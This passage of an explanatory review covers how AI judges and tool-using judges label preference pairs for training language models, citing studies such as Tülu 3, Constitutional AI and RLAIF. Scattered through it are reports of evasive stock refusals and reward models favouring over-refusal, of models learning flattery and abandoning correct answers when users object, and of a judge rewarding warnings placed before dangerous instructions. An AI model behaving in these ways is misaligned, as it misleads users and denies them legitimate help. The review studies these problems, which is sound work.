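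TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python instead. The first letter had 58 Os and the second had 60, so both passed. The program also checked that the text was all in capitals. The second letter failed because it contained some lower-case words, so TIR-Judge chose the first. The count is convincing because a program does not make the mistakes that a language model makes when it counts by reading.

Search results are less dependable. In one pair from Findeis and colleagues' factual test, the better answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa eight storeys and the worse one gives it nine. A judge working from memory may well know the right number. But if the search found an inaccurate travel page that gave the number as nine, the fact checker would mark the wrong claim as true and the right one as false. The model that makes the final choice would see these marks but not the page, so it could not tell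 that the source was poor and might drop a correct verdict.

There is some evidence that search can make an AI judge less accurate. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a judge that checks facts either with Google or from a language model's memory. With GPT-4o mini, overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent using memory and 70.3 per cent using Google. That difference could be chance, but on a set of knowledge questions, accuracy was 68.2 per cent using memory and 60.7 per cent using Google. The researchers suspect that the search results contained irrelevant or unreliable material.

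### When a tool adds independent evidence

A tool can improve on the judge's own opinion only if the tool can check the disputed claim, the tool makes different mistakes from the judge, and the judge takes proper account of the result. TIR-Judge's uneven gains illustrate the first condition. A program can count words or run a function, but it cannot work out from first principles whether a statement about chemistry is true.

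Agreement between the judge and the tool is more informative when they make different mistakes. If each is right on 80 per cent of pairs and their errors are independent, a developer who keeps only the pairs on which they agree will get labels that are about 94 per cent accurate. If they fail on the same pairs, the labels will be only 80 per cent accurate. When the judge writes its own test program, the accuracy falls somewhere between these figures, because the computer does the calculation correctly but the judge decides what to calculate, as the lemon tree problem shows.

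A judge can also rely too heavily on a tool. In one of TIR-Judge's failures, the prompt required a numbered list of exactly 150 words. The answer had seven numbered items, each beginning with a phrase in bold. The judge's program looked for a capital letter straight after the number, but found the asterisks that mark bold text and reported that the answer contained no list items. TIR-Judge gave the answer 1 out of 10. The answer was three words short, so it did not deserve full marks, but it clearly contained a list. A better judge would have noticed that the program's output contradicted the answer and checked the program.

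### From better verdicts to a better model

A more accurate judge should produce better preference labels, but Xu and colleagues left training a model on TIR-Judge's verdicts to future work. They used it to choose the best of several answers from another model. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,139 programming tasks, DeepSeek-Coder's first answers passed 25.0 per cent of the time. The answers TIR-Judge-Zero 8B chose by comparing pairs passed 39.3 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for those chosen by a text-only reasoning judge. This suggests that the winners in TIR-Judge's preference pairs would more often be correct, though it doesn't show how much a model would learn from them.

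Peng and colleagues did train a model. Their score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ adds the results of specific checks to the score from an ordinary reward model:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, each $a_i$ is the result of one check, and $\lambda$ and the $w_i$ are weights, which the team all set to 1. A language model first selects the checks the prompt needs. The instruction check extracts requirements such as a word limit, then writes and runs a Python program for each. The factual check finds a point where the two answers disagree and gathers evidence only about that point, which greatly reduces the number of searches.

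Poor choices of check reduced accuracy. With Llama 3 8B running the system, accuracy on the knowledge questions was 52.9 per cent, barely above chance. It rose to 73.1 per cent when the researchers made the system use the factual check every time.

To test the labels, the team sampled eight answers from Zephyr 7B, an open model, for each of 20,000 prompts and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They trained one copy of Zephyr with DPO on pairs chosen by the reward model alone, and another on pairs chosen by the reward model with the checks.

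| | Before DPO | Reward model alone | Reward model with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 54.8 | 51.6 | 55.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 39.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 43.3 | 52.7 | 58.2 |
| CELLO (complex instructions) | 51.5 | 58.1 | 65.7 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |

Both copies learned from answers to the same prompts by the same model, so the difference in labels probably caused the difference in scores. The checks helped most with following instructions. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the ordinary reward model's labels had made Zephyr worse, while the checked labels left it about where it began.

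External tools can't explain all of these gains. The factual check relied on Llama 3 8B's own knowledge by default, and the training results aren't labeled as using search. The improvement on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA therefore more likely came from a second model's knowledge and a careful procedure than from outside evidence. The instruction check did run code, so its success on IFEval is better evidence that a tool helped, although IFEval tests the same kind of requirement that the code checked.

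The result also depended on which answers were judged. When the team used four existing UltraFeedback answers per prompt, written by various models, the checks improved the IFEval score by only 0.8 points and slightly lowered scores on CELLO, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench. The team also tested the reward model plus a simple score from Llama 3 8B as a judge, and it did much worse than the full checks. They did not train a model on that combination's labels, which would have been a useful further comparison.

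### Whether checkable tasks need a judge

If a program can check whether an answer is right, a developer can reward the target model for passing that check without using an AI judge. This avoids both the judge's biases about length and style and the cost of running it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such rule-based rewards have worked very well in mathematics, instruction-following and some other fields. TIR-Judge's training relies on the same idea, since its team labeled many of the examples using known solutions and automatic checks.

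A judge is still useful when nobody has the solution in advance. TIR-Judge works without a reference answer, so it can write a test for a new problem, though the test may be wrong. Many requests also call for qualities that a program can't check alongside those it can. Findeis and colleagues point out that an annotator who looks only at correctness may miss qualities such as readability. The second letter in the capitals example contains nonsense such as "THEREOOVER". If it had been entirely in capitals, it would have passed every test that TIR-Judge ran, and the judge would have had to decide which letter read better.

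One way to handle a mixed request is to add scores together, as Peng and colleagues do, but someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a user asks for a poem of at least 350 words about eucalyptus trees. A lovely poem of 321 words gets 0.8 from the reward model and 0 from the word count, and a dull one of 360 words gets 0.5 and 1. With both weights at 1, the dull poem wins by 1.5 to 0.8. Lowering the word count's weight to 0.2 makes the lovely poem win by 0.8 to 0.7. Code can establish that the first poem is 29 words short, but how much that matters depends on preference.

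## Whether training gains come from the judge's labels

When a model improves after training on AI-labelled pairs, the gain may come partly from the answers in those pairs, although the judge usually gets the credit. The answers are new and often come from much stronger models, so they might help even if the labels are mediocre. Peng and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the scores. The large open datasets were made to build a good model, so their developers usually changed prompts, answers and labels together.

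The gain from training has four possible explanations, and more than one can hold for the same dataset. The judge's labels may be accurate enough to produce it. The model may be imitating stronger models whose answers are among the candidates. It may be benefiting from corrections to its own answers. Or a consistent contrast between better and worse answers may be enough, even without a judge.

### How UltraFeedback and Tülu 3 made their pairs

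*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, it picked four models at random to answer it from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker open models such as Pythia 12B. The pool included several sizes of model from the same family, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad answers.

GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of doubt) and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. GPT-4 was also in the pool of models that wrote answers, so it sometimes scored its own.

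Three people labelled 400 comparisons from UltraFeedback and three chat tests as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with each person 59.7 per cent of the time on average, about as often as the people agreed with one another (55 to 58 per cent). Chance would give 33 per cent.

The team fitted a reward model to the scores and used reinforcement learning to train UltraLM, a 13B model. Its average win rate on the three chat tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 52.9 to 69.7 per cent. Its average on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. People who judged 266 of the chat comparisons gave the trained model an average win rate of 64.3 per cent, close to GPT-4's 67.3 on the same comparisons. But they differed more on individual tests. On one, people gave the model a win rate of 46 per cent and GPT-4 gave it 61, while on another the win rate from people was 11 points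 higher than GPT-4's.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes a family of open models trained with an updated version of this pipeline. GPT-4o scored four answers per prompt on the same four criteria. The team averaged the scores and, as with UltraFeedback, paired the best answer with a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. The prompts included real user conversations and instructions with added constraints, and some pairs compared an answer from the model in training with one from another model. The 8B model's dataset had 271,409 pairs.

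About 20,000 of those pairs did not require a judge. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to relax one of its constraints, and the answer to the new prompt became the rejected answer to the original prompt. If the original prompt required exactly three examples, for instance, the rejected answer might give five.

The table shows scores before and after DPO.

| | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
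|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 tests | 60.6 | 64.7 | 72.6 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 91.1 | 93.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.7 | 67.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 29.3 | 29.3 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 92.9 | 92.4 |

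AlpacaEval alone accounts for about two-fifths of the 8B model's average gain and over half of the 70B model's. The mathematics gains are more convincing because those tests have known answers. Factual recall didn't improve in either model, so training on the preference pairs probably improved the models' use of existing knowledge and added few new facts.

### Olmo 3 and a pipeline that reused its pairs

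Olmo 3's training relied much less on a judge. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports consistent gains from each of its three post-training stages: fine-tuning on example answers, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning also worked better after DPO than straight after fine-tuning.

For the 7B reasoning model, the label depended only on which model wrote each answer, with Qwen3 32B always preferred to Qwen3 0.6B. The version that answers without extended reasoning used a mixture, which *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists as 125,000 pairs labelled the same way, 125,000 pairs in which GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

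Results can also depend heavily on the training run itself. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. DPO initially made the model less accurate, although the same recipe did not harm an ordinary model. The suspected cause was the two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the sub-networks, because their settings suited the much faster updates of earlier training stages. When both were switched off, DPO improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.

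The Tülu 3 team saw a similar effect while tuning its settings. It trained an early 8B model on the same UltraFeedback pairs with different versions of DPO. The model scored 55.7 on average before this training, and the results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. A comparison of two datasets can therefore be misleading if only one of them had well-chosen settings.

### Imitating a stronger model

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that AI feedback was getting credit for correcting a poor first stage of training. At the time, developers often fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. They asked what would happen if the model were fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers from the start.

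Both pipelines used the same set of prompts. In the standard one, a model was fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 per cent of the prompts, then trained with DPO on pairs of answers to the other 90 per cent, labelled by GPT-4. In the alternative, the model was fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference training. The team tried several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and repeated the comparison with Claude in place of GPT-4.

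AI feedback raised win rates over imitating GPT-3.5, in most cases by more than 10 points. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. The preference stage added little or nothing when GPT-4 supplied both the first-stage answers and the labels, even though the test favoured preference training. The same model labelled the pairs and judged the results, with the same prompt.

A small simulation suggests why. It has 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers rank around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers rank around the 40th. The labels come from the true ranking, so the judge never makes a mistake. The student still ends up worse than a model that imitates the teacher, because the student's own candidates hardly ever include a very good answer, and more accurate labels can't fix that.

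Sharma and colleagues limited their claim to the AI-feedback pipelines of the time, and later results support that caution. The Tülu 3 models had already been trained on strong answers, including some from GPT-4o, before their preference stage, but DPO with GPT-4o's labels raised their average score by about 4 points.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) then compared preference training with imitation, starting both from the 8B Tülu 3 model before DPO. Preference training with chosen answers from a 3B model raised the model's average score more than imitating answers from a 72B model did. They caution that the starting model had already learned from answers even stronger than the 72B model's, which may have left less to gain from further imitation.

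Imitating the chosen answers therefore explains much of the early gain for models whose first-stage data was weak, but it can't explain a gain that appears when those answers are no better than what the model already writes.

### Training on the model's own answers

The Tülu 3 team found that average results were better when the preference data included answers from the model being trained than when it used only other models' answers. Each on-policy pair compared an answer from the 8B model with one from another model, so adding these pairs changed both which models produced the answers and how much the paired answers differed in quality.

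Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether a model needs to train on its own answers, by swapping preference data between two models. Mistral 7B had a win rate of 71.1 per cent after training on pairs made with its own answers and 68.5 per cent with Llama 7B's. Llama reached 45.0 per cent with its own and 47.6 per cent with Mistral's. If a model's own answers were essential, both models should have done worse after the swap, but Llama did slightly better. Neither difference is clear, because each score has a reported uncertainty of about 1.7 points. The base model affected the win rate far more than the source of the answers did.

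They also found that pairs with one answer from the teacher worked better than pairs with two answers from the model itself. This fits their simulation, since the teacher's answers are of a quality that the model rarely reaches alone.

Training can succeed on answers the model didn't write itself, though on-policy answers may still help. In the experiment by Geng and colleagues, 3B and 1.5B models wrote every answer in the pairs used to train an 8B model.

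### Contrast without a judge

Geng and colleagues proposed that preference training can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than the model's own. They called this the delta learning hypothesis, where "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. They first tested it on the number of bold section headings in an answer, which a program can count. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 headings per answer.

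| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training by imitation moved the model towards using three headings. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two examples and far past both, until nearly every word was a heading. When the examples didn't differ in headings, almost nothing changed.

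The main experiment replaced both the strong models that wrote the answers and the judge in the Tülu 3 recipe. The researchers kept the prompts and removed about 6,000 duplicates. They had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one, without checking whether the larger model's answer was better. This saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling and over 90% of the computing needed to write the answers.

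The table gives the average over 11 tests, without the safety tests in the Tülu 3 average.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average |
|---|---|
| None (8B Tülu 3 model before DPO) | 57.2 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, GPT-4o labels | 63.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |

Training on the best set of weak pairs worked as well as training on the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the weak pairs' chosen answers lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The 0.4-point gap between the two models comes entirely from AlpacaEval. Both average 66.1 on the other ten tests.

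It was also the best of three weak sets, and the other two did worse than the original data. A repeat on another model, OLMo 2 7B, is useful because the team had already settled on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pair. OLMo's average was 50.0 before DPO, and it rose to 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with the judge-labelled data made for it.

Why should answers from a weaker model help at all? Geng and colleagues proved a version of the result for a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. Each classifier is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and it is more accurate the closer it points to the perfect direction. On average, preference training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, so any error the teachers share cancels out. The student improves at first if

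$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

- $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher point in the perfect direction, with 1 for a perfect match.
- $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are their errors, meaning the part of each direction (scaled to length one) that is at right angles to the perfect one.
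- The angle brackets measure how far the student's error overlaps with the difference between the teachers' errors.

The left side of the condition grows with the gap between the teachers. The right side is large when the better teacher shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does. Random errors in many dimensions hardly overlap, so the condition usually holds. If the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But language models' errors aren't random. Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make the same mistakes, so the proof is less reassuring for them.

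The team tested how large the gap has to be by making 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fitted the same pattern.

Two datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, the probability of both answers fell. The researchers suspect that when both answers are much better than the trained model's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behaviour.

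Ordering pairs by writer also risks teaching the model any consistent difference between the two writers. Qwen3 32B is far more likely than Qwen3 0.6B to abandon a correct answer when a user objects. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3's size-ordered pairs passed on this tendency much more strongly than its judge-labelled pairs did.

### Changing only the labels

Delta learning shows that training can work without a judge reading the answers. Labels may still matter, because preferring the larger model's answer is itself a fairly accurate way to label pairs. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their Qwen pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer 80.5 per cent of the time.

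They then trained a second model on the same answers with GPT-4o's labels, which were the opposite of the first run's on about a fifth of the pairs. The average score was 63.4 with the size rule and 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7), a slightly lower one on MATH (40.6 against 42.6), and a lower length-controlled score on AlpacaEval. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels also wrote answers about 200 characters longer, which the researchers attribute to GPT-4o's preference for length.

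Reversing a fifth of the labels hardly affected the average, but the reversed pairs were probably not typical. GPT-4o is most likely to disagree with the size rule when the two answers are close in quality, and those labels matter least. Reversing a random fifth could do more damage.

In a separate test, the Tülu 3 team had five judges label the same answers to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. That suggests any of the five would do, but all were capable models, so the test can't show how much worse the results would be with a poor judge. The comparison also lacks a score for the model before training. If training on 10,000 pairs changed it only slightly, the five scores would be close regardless of label quality.

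Two other Tülu 3 experiments support the same conclusion. UltraFeedback has four scored answers per prompt, so the team could make more pairs without new answers. Increasing the number of pairs from 64,000 to 383,000 left average performance about the same, whereas adding new prompts improved it.

The other experiment used about 66,000 pairs whose prompts contained checkable constraints. A program tested whether each chosen answer met the constraints, and only about 26,000 did. In the other pairs, the judge had often either picked the best of several answers that all broke the constraints or missed the violation. Adding the 26,000 verified pairs to the mix raised the instruction-following score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the overall average. The team put the unverified set in its final dataset. The filter removed 60 per cent of the pairs, so having less data may have offset any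 benefit from cleaner data.

### Mixing human and AI labels

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared annotators' separate ratings of two answers with their direct choices between them. The ratings and choices disagreed in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both people and AI judges. Before blaming a judge for disagreeing with people, a developer needs to know how often people's own judgements change with the format.

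Cui and colleagues trained one version of their reward model only on GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores and another on those scores plus three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often each version predicted people's choices.

| Human-labelled test | GPT-4 labels only | GPT-4 and human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% |
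| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% |

The human data helped on the first three tests, which came from the same collections as the added training data, but made no difference on WebGPT, which neither version had trained on. The reward model therefore seems to have learned the preferences of particular groups of annotators from the human labels, with little effect on its judgement elsewhere. Those labels are still valuable to a developer whose users resemble the annotators.

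A cheaper approach is to use human labour only where it helps most. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tries to predict which pairs should go to people and which to an AI judge. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) proposes training a small model on a limited set of labelled pairs and having it label the rest. It argues that a top model's feedback isn't always much better than a weaker model's, which fits the small differences between judges in the Tülu 3 test.

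Comparisons of whole datasets are harder to interpret. The Tülu 3 team took the prompts from several preference datasets, including the human-labelled HelpSteer2, and used its own pipeline to generate new answers and label them with GPT-4o. Models trained on the new versions performed better. The improvement could have come from newer models writing better answers, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4o's labels were better than people's.

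### When the judge's accuracy limits the result

The size of the gap between candidate answers can explain why accuracy matters in some experiments and hardly at all in others. Suppose that with perfect labels the chosen answers would be better than the rejected ones by $\Delta$ points on average, and that the judge reverses a random share $e$ of the labels. The average gap in the training data is then

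$$\Delta_{\text{data}} = (1-e)\Delta - e\Delta = (1-2e)\Delta$$

The table applies this to two invented cases. In the first, the candidates come from models of very different ability. In the second, they are samples from one model.

| | Perfect labels | 5% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models of very different ability | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Samples from one model | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

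In experiments by Geng and colleagues, gains levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. If the same threshold applied here, a judge that was wrong on a fifth of the pairs would barely reduce the gains in the first case but would reduce them considerably in the second. This is a prediction, because the threshold comes from datasets ordered by model size, with no labels deliberately reversed. Real judges also make most of their mistakes on close pairs, so the loss should be smaller than the formula implies.

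These results fit the idea that better labels matter more when the answers being compared come from one model. The five Tülu 3 judges labelled answers from a wide range of models, and changing the judge made little difference. In Anyprefer, all the candidates came from one Llama 2 model, and a better judge raised the mathematics score considerably. Peng and colleagues' checks likewise helped much more with samples from one model than with UltraFeedback's answers, which came from many models.

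A judge's accuracy should matter most in self-rewarding, because all the candidates come from one model and are often close in quality. A developer with a weak judge may gain more from widening the gap in quality, for example by adding answers from a much smaller model, than from using a slightly better judge. The added answers have to differ in the skill that needs work, though, because a larger difference in style won't correct a fact that both models get wrong.

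The formula covers only random mistakes. If a judge makes a consistent mistake, the model learns it as a second contrast alongside the intended one. Even a small contrast can have a large effect. In the heading experiment, a difference of one heading took the model from about 6 headings to 81. GPT-4o's preference for longer responses had a much milder effect, but its labels led to almost the same benchmark average as the size rule's. Two judges can therefore look equivalent on an average over many tests even when the models trained on their labels behave differently.

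A direct test would reverse 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of the labels in two datasets, one with large gaps and one with small gaps. One set of runs would reverse labels at random, and another would reverse only those where the longer answer had lost.

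## Whether AI-labelled pairs make models safer and more honest

A model can improve at mathematics and conversation without becoming safer. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers and users intend, avoids harm and does not deceive. Most of the benchmarks in the earlier experiments do not measure this. A model can even become less safe as it improves in other ways. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained one model on human labels for helpfulness alone, and it became more harmful as training went on. They think it grew more willing to help with dangerous requests.

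### When an AI judge both labels and tests

Suppose an AI judge treats any answer that contains a warning as safe. It labels the training pairs, and the target model learns to add warnings. The same judge then tests the trained model and reports a large gain in safety, even if dangerous instructions still follow the warning. This test is circular because it shows only that the model learned what the judge rewards, not that the judge was right.

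Flattery is one example of how large the error can be. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues found that AI judges picked the more flattering of two otherwise similar answers about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people picked it about half the time. If training only made a model more flattering, these judges would prefer the new version in roughly four comparisons out of five, and people would see no improvement. Testing with another company's judge might not help, since the judges in this experiment came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

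A developer can break the circle by asking people to judge the trained model or by testing it on questions with known answers.

### How Constitutional AI made its labels

*Constitutional AI* is an old but still useful case because the AI labels had an explicit safety goal and people judged the outcome. Its largest models had 52 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones. Anthropic's procedure had six steps.

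1. The team gave a helpful but unsafe model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.
2. The model criticised its own answer under a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. It did this four times. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, plus ordinary helpful ones.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts.
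4. A separate language model read the prompt, both answers and one principle from a second list of 16, and chose between the answers.
5. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and to 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
6. Reinforcement learning trained the model from step 2 to earn high scores from the reward model.

In one example of step 2, the prompt is a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the first answer recommends an app. The criticism is that this invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal, and the new answer advises against it. For step 4, one principle is that the judge should choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

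No person labelled which answers were harmful. But people wrote the principles and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts, and provided all the helpfulness labels, so the model was far from training itself.

The judge's choice in step 4 was a probability. If it gave "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, the label was 0.6/0.8, or 0.75 in favour of A. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than a plain winner and loser. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its reasoning usually favoured one answer clearly, so its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They then limited every label to between 0.4 and 0.6, because the trained models gave more extreme responses without this limit.

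Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.99 trains the reward model towards a gap of 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, while a label of 0.6 trains it towards a gap of only 0.4. Most DPO datasets record only which answer won, so they don't limit the effect of an overconfident judge in this way.

### What crowdworkers found

Crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. They made 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness, across 24 versions of the models. In these comparisons, models trained with AI harm labels were significantly more harmless than those trained entirely on human labels, and less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. They also almost never evaded sensitive questions, whereas the model trained with human harm labels often gave a stock refusal.

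The comparison supports the procedure as a whole, but it can't show how much the AI labels contributed, because it didn't test them fairly against human labels. First, the team told the crowdworkers to prefer a reply that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The people who had labelled the older training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the new instruction probably lowered the scores of the model trained on that data. Second, only the model with AI labels had first learned from the rewritten answers.

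Some overtrained models became harsh towards the user, and others added the same comforting phrases to most replies. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly said no, then told the questioner that they were "valued and worthy". The reward model presumably scored such phrases highly whether or not they suited the conversation. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the team judged this only by reading samples.

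The written criticisms were less reliable than the rewritten answers, and many were inaccurate or overstated. For example, when the prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store, the fourth criticism was that a frank discussion of the law might be too intense for young children, though the prompt mentioned no children. Large models rewrote their answers about as well without any criticism. A reader can therefore inspect a model's stated reasons, but those reasons may have had little effect on the rewritten answer.

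### AI and human labels for the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google ran a cleaner comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They trained one reward model on the original human labels for Anthropic's public harmlessness pairs and another on labels for the same pairs from PaLM 2 Large, a language model of that year. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. Human raters judged 88 per cent of replies harmless after training with AI labels, 76 per cent after training with human labels and 64 per cent before this training.

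The AI labels had matched the human ones on only 69 to 72 per cent of a sample of the pairs, depending on the prompt, yet people found the model trained on the AI labels safer. The human labels may have been noisy, or the AI labels may have been consistent enough for the reward model to learn a clearer rule. Either way, a judge's agreement with existing human labels predicts poorly how safe the trained model will be. The raters considered only harm, however, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100 per cent.

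For helpfulness, AI and human labels worked about equally well. Raters preferred the trained model to the baseline 63 per cent of the time with AI labels and 64 per cent with human ones. Lee and colleagues also used exactly the same model as the judge and as the starting point for training, with its scores out of 10 serving directly as rewards. Raters preferred the result to the baseline 66 per cent of the time. This is rare evidence from human raters that a model can improve by grading itself, though the team did not repeat the test for harmlessness.

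More recent recipes can use AI labels to judge general quality rather than harm. For Tülu 3, for example, GPT-4o applied four criteria, none of which is about harm. The harmlessness results from 2022 and 2023 came from judges told to look for harm, so they may not carry over to labels for general quality.

### Truthful answers and preferred answers

Tests with known answers provide some evidence on whether AI labels make models more truthful. Geng and colleagues compared two sets of labels for the same answers, and GPT-4o's labels led to a higher TruthfulQA score than the size rule did. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular myths, and a model that avoids them can still mislead people in other ways.

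Human approval can also rise while correctness falls. *HRLAIF* (2024) describes a run in which ordinary AI feedback made a model less helpful, because the judge was inaccurate on certain kinds of task and the reward model didn't learn to recognise correct answers. Yet human raters preferred the trained model's answers more often than before, so a developer who relied only on their preferences would have missed the problem.

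The table lists what people or known answers have tested in models trained on AI labels.

| Outcome | How researchers checked it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | Human raters | Fewer than before training |
| Helpfulness in conversation | Human raters | About the same gain as with human labels |
| Accuracy, coverage and coherence of summaries | Human raters, 70 examples | No clear difference from human labels |
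| Common misconceptions | Known answers | Fewer with GPT-4o's labels than with the size rule |
| Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | Known answers | Less common with judge-labelled pairs than with size-ordered ones |
| Deliberate deception | Not tested in these experiments | Unknown |

### Flattery, jargon and vagueness in reward models

Many systems use the labels to train a reward model, which is then used to train the final model. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that this method assumes the reward model faithfully represents the raters' preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested that assumption by changing one feature of an answer at a time.

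The researchers chose five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add more of one feature, then rewrote the result to take it out. Comparing these two versions removes most of the effect of rewriting itself. For each feature, the researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models and three AI judges.

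The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases on average. For reward models, the figure was over 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness but only about 15 per cent for lists, because people liked lists too. Reward models favoured flattery about as often as people did, while AI judges favoured it far more.

The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, the label favoured that answer just 54.4 per cent of the time, yet the reward models strongly favoured jargon. Across all five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the training labels as human, so the experiment shows how a reward model can exaggerate a small bias in its data, but does not show that AI labels introduced the bias.

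The correction adds new training pairs. GPT-4o adds a feature such as jargon to a rejected answer, and the reward model is then trained to prefer the original chosen answer. This reduced average conflict with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, with almost no change in accuracy on RewardBench. Conflict fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, because the models had not favoured either feature more than people did before the correction, and penalised both too much after it.

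People chose the flattering answer about half the time, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would reward flattery just as often. Typical human preferences are therefore the wrong target for a developer who wants a model that tells users when they are wrong.

### Agreement with a user who is wrong

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used questions with known answers to avoid this difficulty. They tested five reward models, three of them from Skywork-Reward-V2, the project that combined human labels with AI judges. The results are therefore relevant to AI-assisted labelling, but they can't separate its effects from those of the human labels.

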